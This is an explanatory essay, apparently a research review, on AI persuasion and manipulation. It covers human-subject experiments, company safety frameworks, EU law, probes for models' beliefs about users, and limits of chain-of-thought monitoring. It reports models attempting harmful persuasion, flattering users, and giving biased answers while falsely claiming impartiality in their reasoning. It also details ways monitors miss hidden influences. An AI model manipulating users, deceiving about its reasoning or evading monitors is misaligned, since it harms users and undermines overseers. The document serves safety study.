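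For persuasion, the first step fails if an AI can change people's minds without planning or strategic deception. If a company had used the MindGames experiment to test whether o3 could manipulate people, it would have judged o3 harmless, because o3 rarely beat the rational bot unless it was given the bot's information and preferences. Yet o3 persuaded real people at least as well as the human players did.

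The second step can also fail, because a company may test a model alone while someone else uses it as part of a larger system. The small British chatbot, for example, became much more persuasive when a reward model chose its replies. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, and Google DeepMind tries to test models with the additions that users are likely to build. These precautions only help if the testers think of the right addition.

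An argument that a model is safe because it can't persuade people can still work if the test measures whether the model changes people's minds, which requires experiments with people, and doesn't assume how the model would do so.

### Manipulative techniques and their effects

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine such experiments on the company's model Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants. They ran one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). They measured how often the model used manipulative techniques (propensity) separately from how much it changed beliefs and behaviour (efficacy).

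Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. The first talked to a model with a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. The second talked to a model with a hidden goal but no such instructions, which was told not to deceive or invent information. The third used no AI and read cards with a one-sided selection of arguments.

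Participants could then act on their opinions. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about £3 to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and could stake a real bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements and could spend their bonus on a trial. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

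A language model then checked the replies about public policy for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the persuading model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when that model had only a goal, but this difference in technique had little effect on the results.

| Subject | AI compared with the cards | Instructions to manipulate compared with a goal alone |
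|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More people strengthened or reversed their opinion, or agreed to sign | No significant difference |
| Finance | More people strengthened or reversed their choice, or staked their bonus | More people strengthened their choice, with no other significant difference |
| Health | Fewer people strengthened their preference when the AI had only a goal, and more reversed it when the AI had instructions to manipulate | More people reversed their preference |

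The contrast between 30.3% and 8.8% is smaller when measured by conversation. Each conversation had at least five exchanges, and if every reply had the same independent chance of containing a cue, about 84% of five-reply conversations in the first group would contain one, compared with 37% in the second. Many people in the second group therefore probably encountered some manipulation. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the effects were equal. Still, counting cues would have made one version look more than three times as manipulative as the other, although their measured effects on policy opinions were similar.

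People changed their beliefs less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned other groups. These correlations are weak evidence that the tactics caused the difference, since a model might appeal to guilt because the listener is already resisting.

A safety test therefore needs to both count cues and measure the change in opinion. Counting cues alone would miss a persuader that relies on a long list of facts, or on a reward model that has learned which statistics persuade people. Measuring only the change in opinion would treat honest and manipulative persuasion alike, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call this measure "persuasive" efficacy. If cues had reliably predicted effects, companies could have counted them before release and skipped most experiments with people.

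Results from one country may not apply in another. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the health and policy experiments, the Indian participants were more likely to act but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. The researchers pooled the three groups for these comparisons, so some of the differences may reflect how readily people sign petitions or spend a bonus, regardless of what persuades them. But a company that tested a model only on British volunteers could easily misjudge its effects in India.

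Both versions of the model also had a goal, so the experiments don't show how often the model manipulates people without being asked to persuade them, as GPT-4o did after its April 2025 update. The researchers also could not ethically risk serious harm to participants, so they used small stakes instead.

### Willingness to persuade

A model may be able to persuade people of something but refuse to try. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) measured whether models try, using a test called the Attempt to Persuade Eval. The researchers instruct one model to persuade a second, which plays the listener, and a third judges whether the first is trying. The 600 topics range from whether cake is better than pie to whether the user should kidnap people for ransom. Because no person hears the arguments, the test can cover topics that would be unethical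 to test on people.

Many models attempted persuasion even on the most harmful topics. GPT-4o-mini argued for using a wrench to attack strangers in a crowd. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still attempted persuasion in about 30% of cases on these topics. GPT-4o refused 10% to 40% of the plainly harmful requests, but almost never refused after the researchers trained it further on harmful examples.

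These models are now old, and developers can quickly change what a model is willing to argue for. After the researchers reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried to recruit a simulated user to the terrorist group ISIS, Google released a version that was at least 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme positions. The GPT-4o result shows that further training can also undo such improvements. A refusal therefore reflects how a company trained its model and is poor evidence that the model would be unpersuasive if someone else controlled it.

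Willingness to argue is also only one part of influence. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute divides influence into three abilities: deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking. The institute counts misinforming a user as deception only if the model does it deliberately and strategically. Relationship-seeking means encouraging users to treat the model as a social partner, for example by mirroring their emotions. The abilities often work together, as when a chatbot uses the trust it has built to make an argument more convincing.

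One of the institute's experiments shows why a test of deception would not cover all three. Over a month, 3,500 people talked to models that were relationship-seeking to different degrees. The researchers varied this by adjusting the models' internal activity, so the behavior did not require the models to plan to win anyone's affection. People sought more companionship from the AI while enjoying it less, and became most attached to the moderately relationship-seeking versions. The conversations improved their mood at the time but had no lasting social or psychological benefit.

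Gausen ranks ways of testing influence roughly by cost. The cheapest tests check whether a model refuses requests. The others, in order of increasing cost, are simulated conversations, attempts by experts to provoke bad behaviour, analysis of real chat logs, and randomised experiments with people. Testers mostly use refusal checks and simulated conversations, which show what the model does but can't show how it affects people. Influence depends on who the user is and how long the conversations continue, so even a good experiment with people may not predict what happens after release.

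### What AI companies track

The leading companies disagree about whether persuasion is one of the most serious risks of AI. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked it alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. Its recent models had already reached a "medium" level of persuasion risk by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

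OpenAI explained that the framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules against political manipulation and its investigations of misuse. This is a defensible way to keep the framework focused, since a change in political opinion rarely causes deaths and often wears off. But in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that persuasion isn't even on the company's list of risks that need more research.

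One form of persuasion remains on that list. OpenAI's research category for "long-range autonomy" includes social engineering (tricking people into giving access or help) when a model does it as part of a long series of actions that no human directs. That description fits the agent that created fake identities to get malicious code accepted, but not a chatbot that only chooses its next reply.

OpenAI brought manipulation back in another document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with Californian and European law. The framework lists manipulation as one of four categories of risk, covering uses such as election interference and influence operations. OpenAI describes tiers of increasingly dangerous ability for the other three categories, but not for manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation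 risks better than testing models beforehand.

Gausen's point that users and context matter gives that argument some support. But monitoring can only find a problem after the model has begun talking to people. It also requires access to the conversations, which a company doesn't have when someone else runs a downloaded copy of its model. OpenAI (2026) says it still bases its approach to the most serious risks on the Preparedness Framework, which doesn't track persuasion.

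By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation that September, and kept it as an exploratory level in the April 2026 version. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in important situations, in ways likely to cause severe, large-scale harm. The definition concerns the effect on people, so a system could reach the level without being able to plan.

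Even so, some unplanned manipulation would fall outside Google DeepMind's levels. The company classifies harmful manipulation as misuse, so that level covers people who exploit a persuasive model. Its level for models that might escape human control concerns stealth and awareness of their situation. A chatbot that learns from thumbs-up ratings to flatter users involves no misuse and requires no stealth. The April 2026 version added lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe, though none concerns manipulation. Flattery would therefore not trigger the framework's safeguards, but the company has other safety practices for less extreme risks and may address it there.

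The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned systems in important roles, and for automated research, but not for persuasion. Manipulation matters in the policy mainly as a sign of misalignment. Anthropic expects that, as the risk of sabotage becomes harder to rule out, developers may need evidence that their models are not inclined to deceive or manipulate users.

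Anthropic also has a separate framework for complying with the law. Its announcement in December 2025 didn't list manipulation among the risks the framework covers, but a later Anthropic page on its voluntary commitments includes it. Like OpenAI, Anthropic covers manipulation in the document written for regulators but sets no threshold for it in its main policy.

### What European law prohibits

The EU AI Act deals with manipulation partly by banning certain practices. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 prohibits practices that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit people's vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Because this condition depends on effects, a system could meet it without planning anything, and a deliberate attempt at manipulation would not meet it if it was unlikely to hurt anyone.

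Whether Article 5 prohibits a system depends on its technique as well as the harm it does. A chatbot that encourages a vulnerable person's drug use might well satisfy both parts of the test. A campaign's chatbot that wins over voters with long lists of mostly accurate facts would be much harder to prohibit, even if it decided an election. Facts are not subliminal, and it would be difficult to show that any particular voter had suffered significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, and they designed their experiments partly to detect the small ones.

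A second set of rules requires companies to look for risks in advance. The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, though following it does not prove compliance. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives o3 and Claude 4 Opus as examples from the time of publication.

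Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that companies following the code must always assess. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the code, describes this risk as the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. This covers a shallow persuader used in a campaign if "strategic" can refer to the people running the campaign, but not if the system itself must have a strategy. Either way, the description fits an influence operation much better than a popular chatbot that gradually learns to flatter everyone.

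The code was already shaping company documents in 2026. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, is the company's public summary of how it follows the code. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Small systems tuned to persuade

Rules for the most advanced models can fail to cover a small system tuned to persuade. Some laws decide which models they cover partly by how much computation was used to train them, and OpenAI's governance framework depends on such thresholds. In the British experiments, selecting replies with a reward model added 2.32 points on average to the Llama models' persuasion. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in training computation, a developer would need about 29 times as much computation to get the same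 gain from a larger model (10 to the power of 2.32/1.59). A threshold based on the chatbot's own training would not reflect the gain from selection.

The European rules are more likely to cover further training by the original developer. METR quotes guidance from the European Commission that treats any later development by the same provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. This would apply if OpenAI tuned one of its own large models to be more persuasive. It doesn't settle whether the rules apply when a campaign downloads another company's small model and tunes it.

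OpenAI's voluntary framework is looser. Tuned versions of a model that was below the company's "High" capability thresholds ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company in Fortune (2025) for no longer requiring safety tests of tuned models. The gap is especially wide for persuasion, because the framework has no threshold for it.

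Size thresholds have practical advantages. A regulator can apply them before a model is released, and they spare thousands of small developers from paying for tests of harmless products. Anthropic supports California's AI safety law partly because it exempts smaller companies. The largest companies also have the largest audiences. But a political campaign with millions of phone numbers, or a social media company with existing users, could also reach many people.

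A threshold could instead depend on how a system is used, for example whether its operator trains it on changes in people's opinions or chooses replies by their predicted effect on those opinions. This would cover the small British chatbot without requiring anyone to judge whether it planned anything. It would also cover beneficial uses such as vaccination campaigns, so the rule would need to consider how many people the system reaches and the likely harm. Without such a rule, a small operator in the EU might have no duty to test its persuader in advance. Article 5 could still apply, but someone would first have to discover the system and show that it was likely to cause significant harm.

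## Would looking for deep causal reasoning pick out the dangerous persuaders?

Instead of regulating systems by size or use, an overseer could look for evidence that a system has a causal model of its listeners' beliefs and wishes, and treat that as a warning sign. *Language Models Model Us*, a post about what language models can infer from a person's writing, argues that sophisticated deception requires a strong model of what the listener believes, because a deceiver who says something unbelievable loses the listener's trust.

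Deep causal reasoning is a useful warning sign only if dangerous persuaders show it more often than harmless systems do. Whether they do depends partly on how an overseer looks for it.

### Games and questions

One way to look for deep causal reasoning is to use a controlled game such as MindGames, in which Moore and colleagues treat above-chance success in the HIDDEN condition as the sign of planning theory of mind. Passing is fairly good evidence of the ability, although they acknowledge that simple tricks might also beat random play. But failing is poor evidence that a model is safe, because o3 failed and still persuaded people. The result can also depend on the prompt, since o1-preview did three times as well after seeing one example of good play.

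Another way is to watch whether a system asks diagnostic questions before it argues. Human players did this when they faced the rational bot, but the habit is an unreliable sign. When people played the listener's role, o3 asked 2.2 questions per game if it could already see what the listener knew and wanted, and only 0.4 if it couldn't and so had more need to ask. A chatbot instructed to draw out people's views will also ask questions first, whether or not it can use the replies. Nor do questions necessarily signal danger, since good doctors and tutors ask them too.

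### Beliefs inside the network

Researchers can also look inside a language model for representations of other people's beliefs. As the model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from the activations, such as what a character in a story believes. If changing the activations changes the model's answer in the expected way, the model probably uses that information.

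*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed accounts of how a language model tracks what characters believe. In the paper's stories, Bob might fill one container with beer and Carla another with coffee. Llama-3-70B labels the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance, and stores the labels for Carla and her container alongside "coffee". When asked what Carla thinks is in her container, the model finds the matching labels, which point to "second drink", and then looks up the word in a later step. If the story says that Bob can see Carla, the model also adds her action to what Bob knows.

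To test this account, the researchers copied activations from a story in which the answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. The model's answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", the first drink in the original story. The activations must have contained the label, because the word itself would have changed the answer to "tea". Copying from later layers did produce "tea". The result held across 80 cases, but all of them were simple stories with two characters.

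Smaller models can also separate belief from reality. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that one part of the activations holds a colour and another selects whether the model reports Anna's belief or the fact. The ability appeared between 3 and 7 billion parameters. They did not test whether the models could predict what Anna would do because of her belief, as a persuader would need to.

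This mechanism isn't specific to minds either. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a companion paper by the same team, found that models also use it to separate a flower's real colour from its colour in a painting, in the past or in a hypothetical situation. A monitor that watched for the mechanism could therefore flag a conversation about art.

### Models of the user

Anna is a character in a story, but a persuader needs a model of the person it is talking to. Ordinary chatbots appear to have one. Chen, Wu and colleagues found an interpretable "User Model" in several open chatbots (*What Kind of User Are You?*).

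Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, went further by editing such models. They asked three chatbots (7 to 8 billion parameters) multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of their users, such as education, emotional state and whether the user wanted truth or confirmation. They compressed the relevant activations into 128 numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing these numbers changed the targeted belief about the user 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random edits.

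The small British chatbot was built on Llama-3.1-8B, so it probably contained a user model too. But Hackenburg and colleagues added a reward model without changing the chatbot itself, so inspecting its network would give the same result for the 6-point persuader and the 9-point one. The result would probably be similar for a harmless homework helper built on the same model.

User models also have a safety function. When Holmov and colleagues edited Llama's user model to represent the user's intent as benign instead of hostile, its refusal rate on the same harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. A developer who removed the user model to pass an inspection might therefore make the chatbot easier to misuse.

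Stronger models also adapt to their users. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (*user awareness in frontier models*) told Claude Sonnet 5 who it was talking to. The model was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, than from ordinary users. Its written reasoning rarely mentioned the user's identity.

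Finding a belief in a system's activations doesn't show that the belief guides its actions. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models play repeated games against opponents with fixed habits. Probes recovered fairly accurate estimates of those habits from the models' activations, but the models used them poorly. Choosing the best move given the probe's estimates would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. A persuader could similarly contain a good model of its listener and make little use of it.

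A listener model can also do harm without deep reasoning. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect assumptions such as "the user is seeking validation". Strengthening these assumptions in two Llama models made their replies more validating. The assumptions can be wrong. People in the study read messages written to hint at a wish for reassurance. When a message was addressed to another person, they thought the writer mainly wanted comfort or encouragement 94% of the time. When they imagined sending it to an AI, they expected that kind of support only 58% of the time. A more accurate model of the user might therefore reduce flattery, and a rule that discouraged listener models could increase it.

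Current tools also make mistakes. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, larger models represent other people's beliefs more reliably, but these representations can change with irrelevant details of wording. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into ordinary text, so researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. It helped to explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The model had apparently inferred that Russian was the user's first language. But the tool sometimes invents details, so an overseer would need other evidence before acting on its output.

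### Misses and false alarms

An invented example shows how these problems combine. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems are harmful persuaders, and only 20 of those reason deeply about their listeners. Of the 900 harmless systems, 100 also reason this way, including tutors and counselling chatbots. A monitor flags 90% of the systems that reason deeply and 5% of the rest.

| | Reason deeply | Flagged | Do not | Flagged | Total flagged |
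|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20 | 18 | 80 | 4 | 22 |
| Harmless | 100 | 90 | 800 | 40 | 130 |

The monitor misses 78 of the 100 harmful systems, and only 22 of the 152 systems it flags, about one in seven, are harmful. Picking 152 systems at random would catch about 15 harmful ones, so the monitor does only a little better than chance.

Better detection would barely help, because deep reasoning and harm don't occur together often enough. A perfect detector of deep reasoning would flag 120 systems, 20 of them harmful. The imperfect monitor catches 22 harmful systems, including four shallow ones that it flags by mistake.

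The result depends heavily on the share of harmful persuaders that reason deeply, which nobody knows. If that share is *s*, the monitor catches 5 + 85*s* of the 100 harmful systems. It raises 130 false alarms whatever the value of *s*.

| Share of harmful systems that reason deeply | Harmful systems caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 4% |
| 11% | 14 | 10% |
| 20% | 22 | 14% |
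| 60% | 56 | 30% |
| 100% | 90 | 41% |

If 11% of harmful systems reason deeply, they do so about as often as harmless ones, and a flag doesn't help identify which systems are harmful. If the share is lower, a flagged system is less likely to be harmful than one picked at random. If every harmful persuader reasoned deeply, the monitor would catch 90 of them, which might well justify the false alarms.

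The break-even point will probably rise as ordinary assistants improve. If half of the harmless systems reasoned deeply about their users, the monitor would wrongly flag about 428 of them. If the share of harmful systems that reason deeply stayed at 20%, only one flag in 20 would then be right, because the monitor would be detecting capability more than danger.

### Weighing systems by the harm they do

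The best defence of the proposal is that harmful systems should not all count equally, as they do in these calculations. A chatbot that flatters people into buying worse headphones does far less damage than one that spends months talking an official into handing over a password. Persuading the official is also much more likely to require a causal model of the listener.

Suppose, in the original example, that each harmful system that reasons deeply does *k* times as much harm as each of the others. The share of total harm that comes from flagged systems is then

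(18*k* + 4) / (20*k* + 80)

The share of harm caught is 22% when *k* is 1, passes 50% at 4.5 and reaches about 76% at 20. A monitor that misses most harmful systems could therefore still catch most of the harm, but only if overseers act sensibly on the flags. Reviewing the 152 flagged systems more closely may be worthwhile, but banning them all would remove 130 harmless ones.

Some evidence suggests that modelling the listener makes a system more persuasive. Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, gave a 3-billion-parameter persuader extra components that prompted it to consider possible objections and predicted how far the listener agreed with each. The persuader outperformed GPT-4o by 39.4% in relative terms. However, the listeners were other language models, and predicting agreement with an objection doesn't necessarily require a causal model of why someone agrees.

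The defence is convincing for targeted deception but much less so for mass influence. A shallow system that slightly influences millions of people, or encourages delusions in a small fraction of them, could do more total harm than a skilled deceiver with one victim. In that case *k* would be below 1 and the monitor would miss most of the harm. The sign therefore seems useful for deciding which systems need tests for long, targeted deception, but its absence is a poor reason to skip persuasion tests.

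### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct evidence would come from running the same games and internal tests on systems that have manipulated people and on similar systems that haven't. This would give a rough estimate of how often systems in each group reason deeply. It would need many cases, including some that people found without looking for deep reasoning.

Experiments could also test whether persuasion depends on the listener model. Researchers could scramble a chatbot's beliefs about its user during real conversations, perhaps with the editing method of Holmov and colleagues, and measure how much less the user's opinions changed. They would need to check that the chatbot still wrote and argued normally. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) uses probes to identify where in a conversation persuasion succeeds, and these could help show whether the edits mattered at those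 points. If scrambling made little difference, the listener model would be a poor warning sign even in systems that had one.

The listeners in such an experiment should include people who are hard to persuade. Moore and colleagues propose varying how carefully listeners think about a message, and checking whether people who do well against the rational bot are also better at ordinary persuasion. Researchers could run the same tests with a large set of AI models. If the two skills correlate strongly when listeners are careful but weakly otherwise, that would support using the sign only for targeted deception.

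Estimating *k* would be harder, because nobody can ethically run a months-long deception that risks serious harm. Researchers would have to rely on simulated targets and records of real incidents. Those records would need to include the small harms that shallow systems do to many people, even though victims may never notice or report them.

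## Can reading a model's written reasoning reveal manipulation that needs no reasoning?

AI companies often have a second model read a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google finds this one of its most effective ways to monitor its models. The monitor reads ordinary language, so nobody has to know how a network represents a listener's beliefs. But it can only find signs of manipulation that appear in the written reasoning.

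### Why some reasoning has to appear in the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model must sometimes write its reasoning down. A language model chooses each word by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use the results of the layers below it, for both the current word and earlier ones. A result from a higher layer can reach the lower layers only if it is written as a word, which the model then reads with the rest of the text. A calculation with more successive steps than the stack allows must therefore pass through the text. Similarly, most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but need paper for 4,829 times 7,316.

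Models also write out reasoning when they could do the task without it. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud. They consider it less reliable for monitoring than cases where a model has to write out its reasoning, because a change in training could remove the propensity.

Written reasoning is load-bearing if the model could not have produced its answer without it. A simple test is to stop the model from writing out its reasoning and see whether it can still do the task. If it can, the written reasoning may still accurately describe how the model reached its answer, but it may also be incomplete, or justify an answer the model would have given anyway.

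Even when a model needs written reasoning to complete a task, the text may leave out something that matters. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could write harmless-looking steps while the incriminating reasoning stays inside the network. They expect many of the most severe harms to require planning and therefore written reasoning, but they call this an open question and acknowledge that some dangerous tasks may need little reasoning.

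### Does a flattering reply need written reasoning?

A model can probably praise a business plan without writing any reasoning first. GPT-4o flattered its users in April 2025 without a chain of thought, and the therapy chatbot in the study by Williams and colleagues learned its harmful replies without one too. The chatbot later wrote manipulative reasoning that could have alerted a monitor, but it didn't need that reasoning to give harmful replies. One-sided replies can be just as easy, since a model can open with a popular statistic without working anything out.

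Persuasion is more likely to need written reasoning when it depends on what a particular listener believes. For example, a model would probably have to write down some of its reasoning to win the hidden version of MindGames by questioning the target. Reading the chain of thought should therefore detect manipulation better in persuaders that model their listeners than in those that don't.

### Instructions and passing remarks

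Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested monitoring on influences that need little reasoning. They gave seven reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 3 Mini, four types of task, recorded their usual answers, and then repeated each task with an extra detail that might sway the model. For example, a user choosing between Gmail and Proton Mail remarked in passing that Gmail's owner apparently lobbies against open-source projects.

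Such a remark is an implicit influence, meaning something in the context that shifts the model's answer although nobody told the model to act on it or hide it. In a matched version, the user told the model to act on the same detail and not to mention it, but the model's reasoning often revealed it.

A monitor based on GPT-5 then read the reasoning and judged whether the detail had influenced the answer. The researchers told it exactly which detail to look for, which made the task easier. The table shows the share of changed answers or shifted ratings in which the monitor detected the influence.

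| Task | Example of an implicit influence | Caught after an instruction | Caught after an implicit influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | An email provider lobbies against open-source projects | 62% | 16% |
| Ratings of essays, poems, job applicants and patients | The essay is by the grader's boss | 68% | 57% |
| Hard exam questions | The right answers to all the worked examples are in the same position | 60% | 19% |
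| Writing code | A colleague keeps praising a different software library | 94% | 93% |

The remarks changed between 31% and 53% of each model's everyday choices, but the monitor usually did not detect them in the reasoning.

The coding results were very different, perhaps because the coding prompts listed no libraries to choose from, so the remark was often the only thing in the prompt that favoured one library over another. The everyday prompts described practical merits of both options, which gave a model that changed its recommendation other reasons to cite.

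Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, found something similar when they trained small models to rely on hints such as a user's guess at the answer. In maths, a model's written steps might lead to 50 while its final answer was 60, the number in the hint. Mismatches like this helped monitors that read the reasoning, but they helped less with common-sense questions, where many arguments can support the same answer. Advice about politics or relationships is more like the common-sense questions.

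### When the influence itself takes reasoning

Duzan and Cooper Stickland also tested influences that a model could not act on without working something out. They scattered facts about who owned whom through the prompt, instead of stating that an airline's parent company had underpaid its workers. A model could connect the airline to the guilty company only by following a chain of owners. They also mentioned a second, unconnected guilty company near the other airline in the text, so that guessing from nearby words would not work.

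Three of the models traced six-step chains correctly at least 95% of the time with written reasoning, but only 35% to 48% of the time without it (guessing would give 25%). On everyday choices that suited this treatment, the monitor's detection rate rose from 12% to 51% overall, and from 6% to 76% for Claude Opus 4.5. The monitor still missed about half of the changed answers, perhaps because a model can trace the owners in its reasoning and then justify its choice by price.

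Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 could follow six steps without writing anything, so the researchers gave them chains of 15. If stronger models can do more without writing, they will need to write out their reasoning less often, and monitors will have less to read for the same task.

Ordinary instructions to stay on topic made the remarks harder to detect. In one test, the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) included an instruction to focus on practical factors such as price and convenience. Detection on everyday choices fell from 16% to 5%, although the remarks changed almost as many answers as before. Similar instructions lowered detection from 57% to 25% for ratings and from 93% to 57% for coding. A company might add such instructions to make its chatbot fairer, but they would mainly change what the chatbot wrote about.

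### How this compares with broader tests

Other tests of monitoring have had better results. Guan and colleagues ran a broad set of them for *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), and Duzan and Cooper Stickland put the overall score at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. They calculated the same score for their own experiment:

score = C × √(A × B)

C is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags. A is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly does not flag when the detail is in the prompt, and B is the same share when the detail is absent. For passing remarks in everyday choices, the score was 0.162 × √(0.971 × 0.994), or about 0.16. The scores for implicit influences were 0.18 on exam questions, 0.49 on ratings and 0.81 on coding.

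Guan and colleagues test both instructed and implicit influences, but on different tasks, so their average doesn't show how much the type of influence matters. The score also weakens one of Duzan and Cooper Stickland's own comparisons. For ratings, the monitor scored 0.50 on instructed influences, almost the same as on implicit ones, because it caught more of the instructed influences but also raised more false alarms.

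The monitor's judgements seem reasonable, since they matched a human reader's in 88% of 120 cases. But some of the remarks, such as one about a hidden fee, were good reasons to change a recommendation, and missing those would not harm the user. For the Claude models, the monitor could read only summaries of the reasoning.

### Influencing a model and manipulating a user

The experiment measures influence on a model rather than manipulation of a person. Nobody acted on the recommendations, and the models had no goal of changing anyone's mind. The findings show that a model's reasoning can leave out a cause of its answer, but someone monitoring for persuasion would need to know more than that.

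These findings apply most directly to flattery. Someone who writes "I've put my savings into this" before asking about a business plan has given the model a detail that may shift its answer, without telling it to use that detail. The monitor's poor results on everyday choices suggest that it could easily miss this influence.

Some evidence about flattery is more encouraging. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open models exam questions with misleading hints. One type of hint claimed that a professor favoured a wrong answer. When models followed this hint, words such as "professor" or "expert" were missing from both the reasoning and the answer in only 2.4% of cases. Across all six types of hint, the relevant words were missing from both in 11.8% of cases and appeared only in the reasoning in another 55.4%. A monitor that read only the answers would have missed those.

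However, Young's keyword search counted any mention of the professor, even one that dismissed their opinion. A companion study using a language model as the judge found that models acknowledged this type of hint least often in their reasoning. Deferring to a professor on an exam question is also quite different from telling an anxious user that their plan is brilliant.

The experiment is less informative about habits that a model learned in training. If a chatbot has learned to praise every plan, no remark in the prompt explains the praise, and a monitor wouldn't know which detail to look for. The reasoning might contain only "I should be encouraging and specific", which an honest and kind assistant could also write.

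### Answers shaped by a model's values

Some answers mislead users in a direction that the model favours. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend: they would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number, and to a bad one otherwise. Another version swapped the two causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so if a model ignored the bet, its estimates would send the donation to the good cause about half the time.

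Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured it about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. To estimate how many answers the bet had changed, suppose that a share *b* of answers always lands on the good side and the rest land there half the time:

*b* + (1 − *b*) / 2 = 0.9

This gives *b* = 0.8, so the bet biased about 80% of the answers. Nobody can tell which ones, so the researchers counted the fewest false denials consistent with that figure. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers favour the good cause and 80 are biased. If the reasoning denies any bias in 40 of the 90 favourable answers, the other 50 can account for at most 50 of the biased answers, so at least 30 biased answers include a false denial.

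By this method, many of Claude's biased answers came with reasoning in which it claimed to ignore the bet. In one example, the good cause would win if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and moved to 48 million, which it called its honest answer. It then moved to 41 million and finally 36 million. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6, an open model, often wrote in their reasoning that they were aiming for an answer that favored the good cause. A reader who ignored Claude's claims of honesty and compared its successive estimates might have become suspicious. But in a separate test, a monitor generally had the most difficulty detecting the bet's influence in the Claude models.

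Other questions were closer to ordinary advice. When a user thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave lower probabilities if the company was Anthropic, their developer. Their reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely mentioned its effect on the estimate. When a user was considering leaving their job for a better-paid but duller one, the models presented the relevant research as more favourable to leaving if the offer came from Anthropic, and their reasoning usually didn't mention any bias.

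Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies. GPT models showed no bias towards their own developer in the investment question, but they may have had a weaker preference. The biases were often small, and the system prompt used in Claude's app often greatly reduced the bias in the giraffe test. The researchers didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's beliefs.

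### When training silences the reasoning

Training can remove evidence of a behaviour from a model's written reasoning without removing the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn reward without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning.

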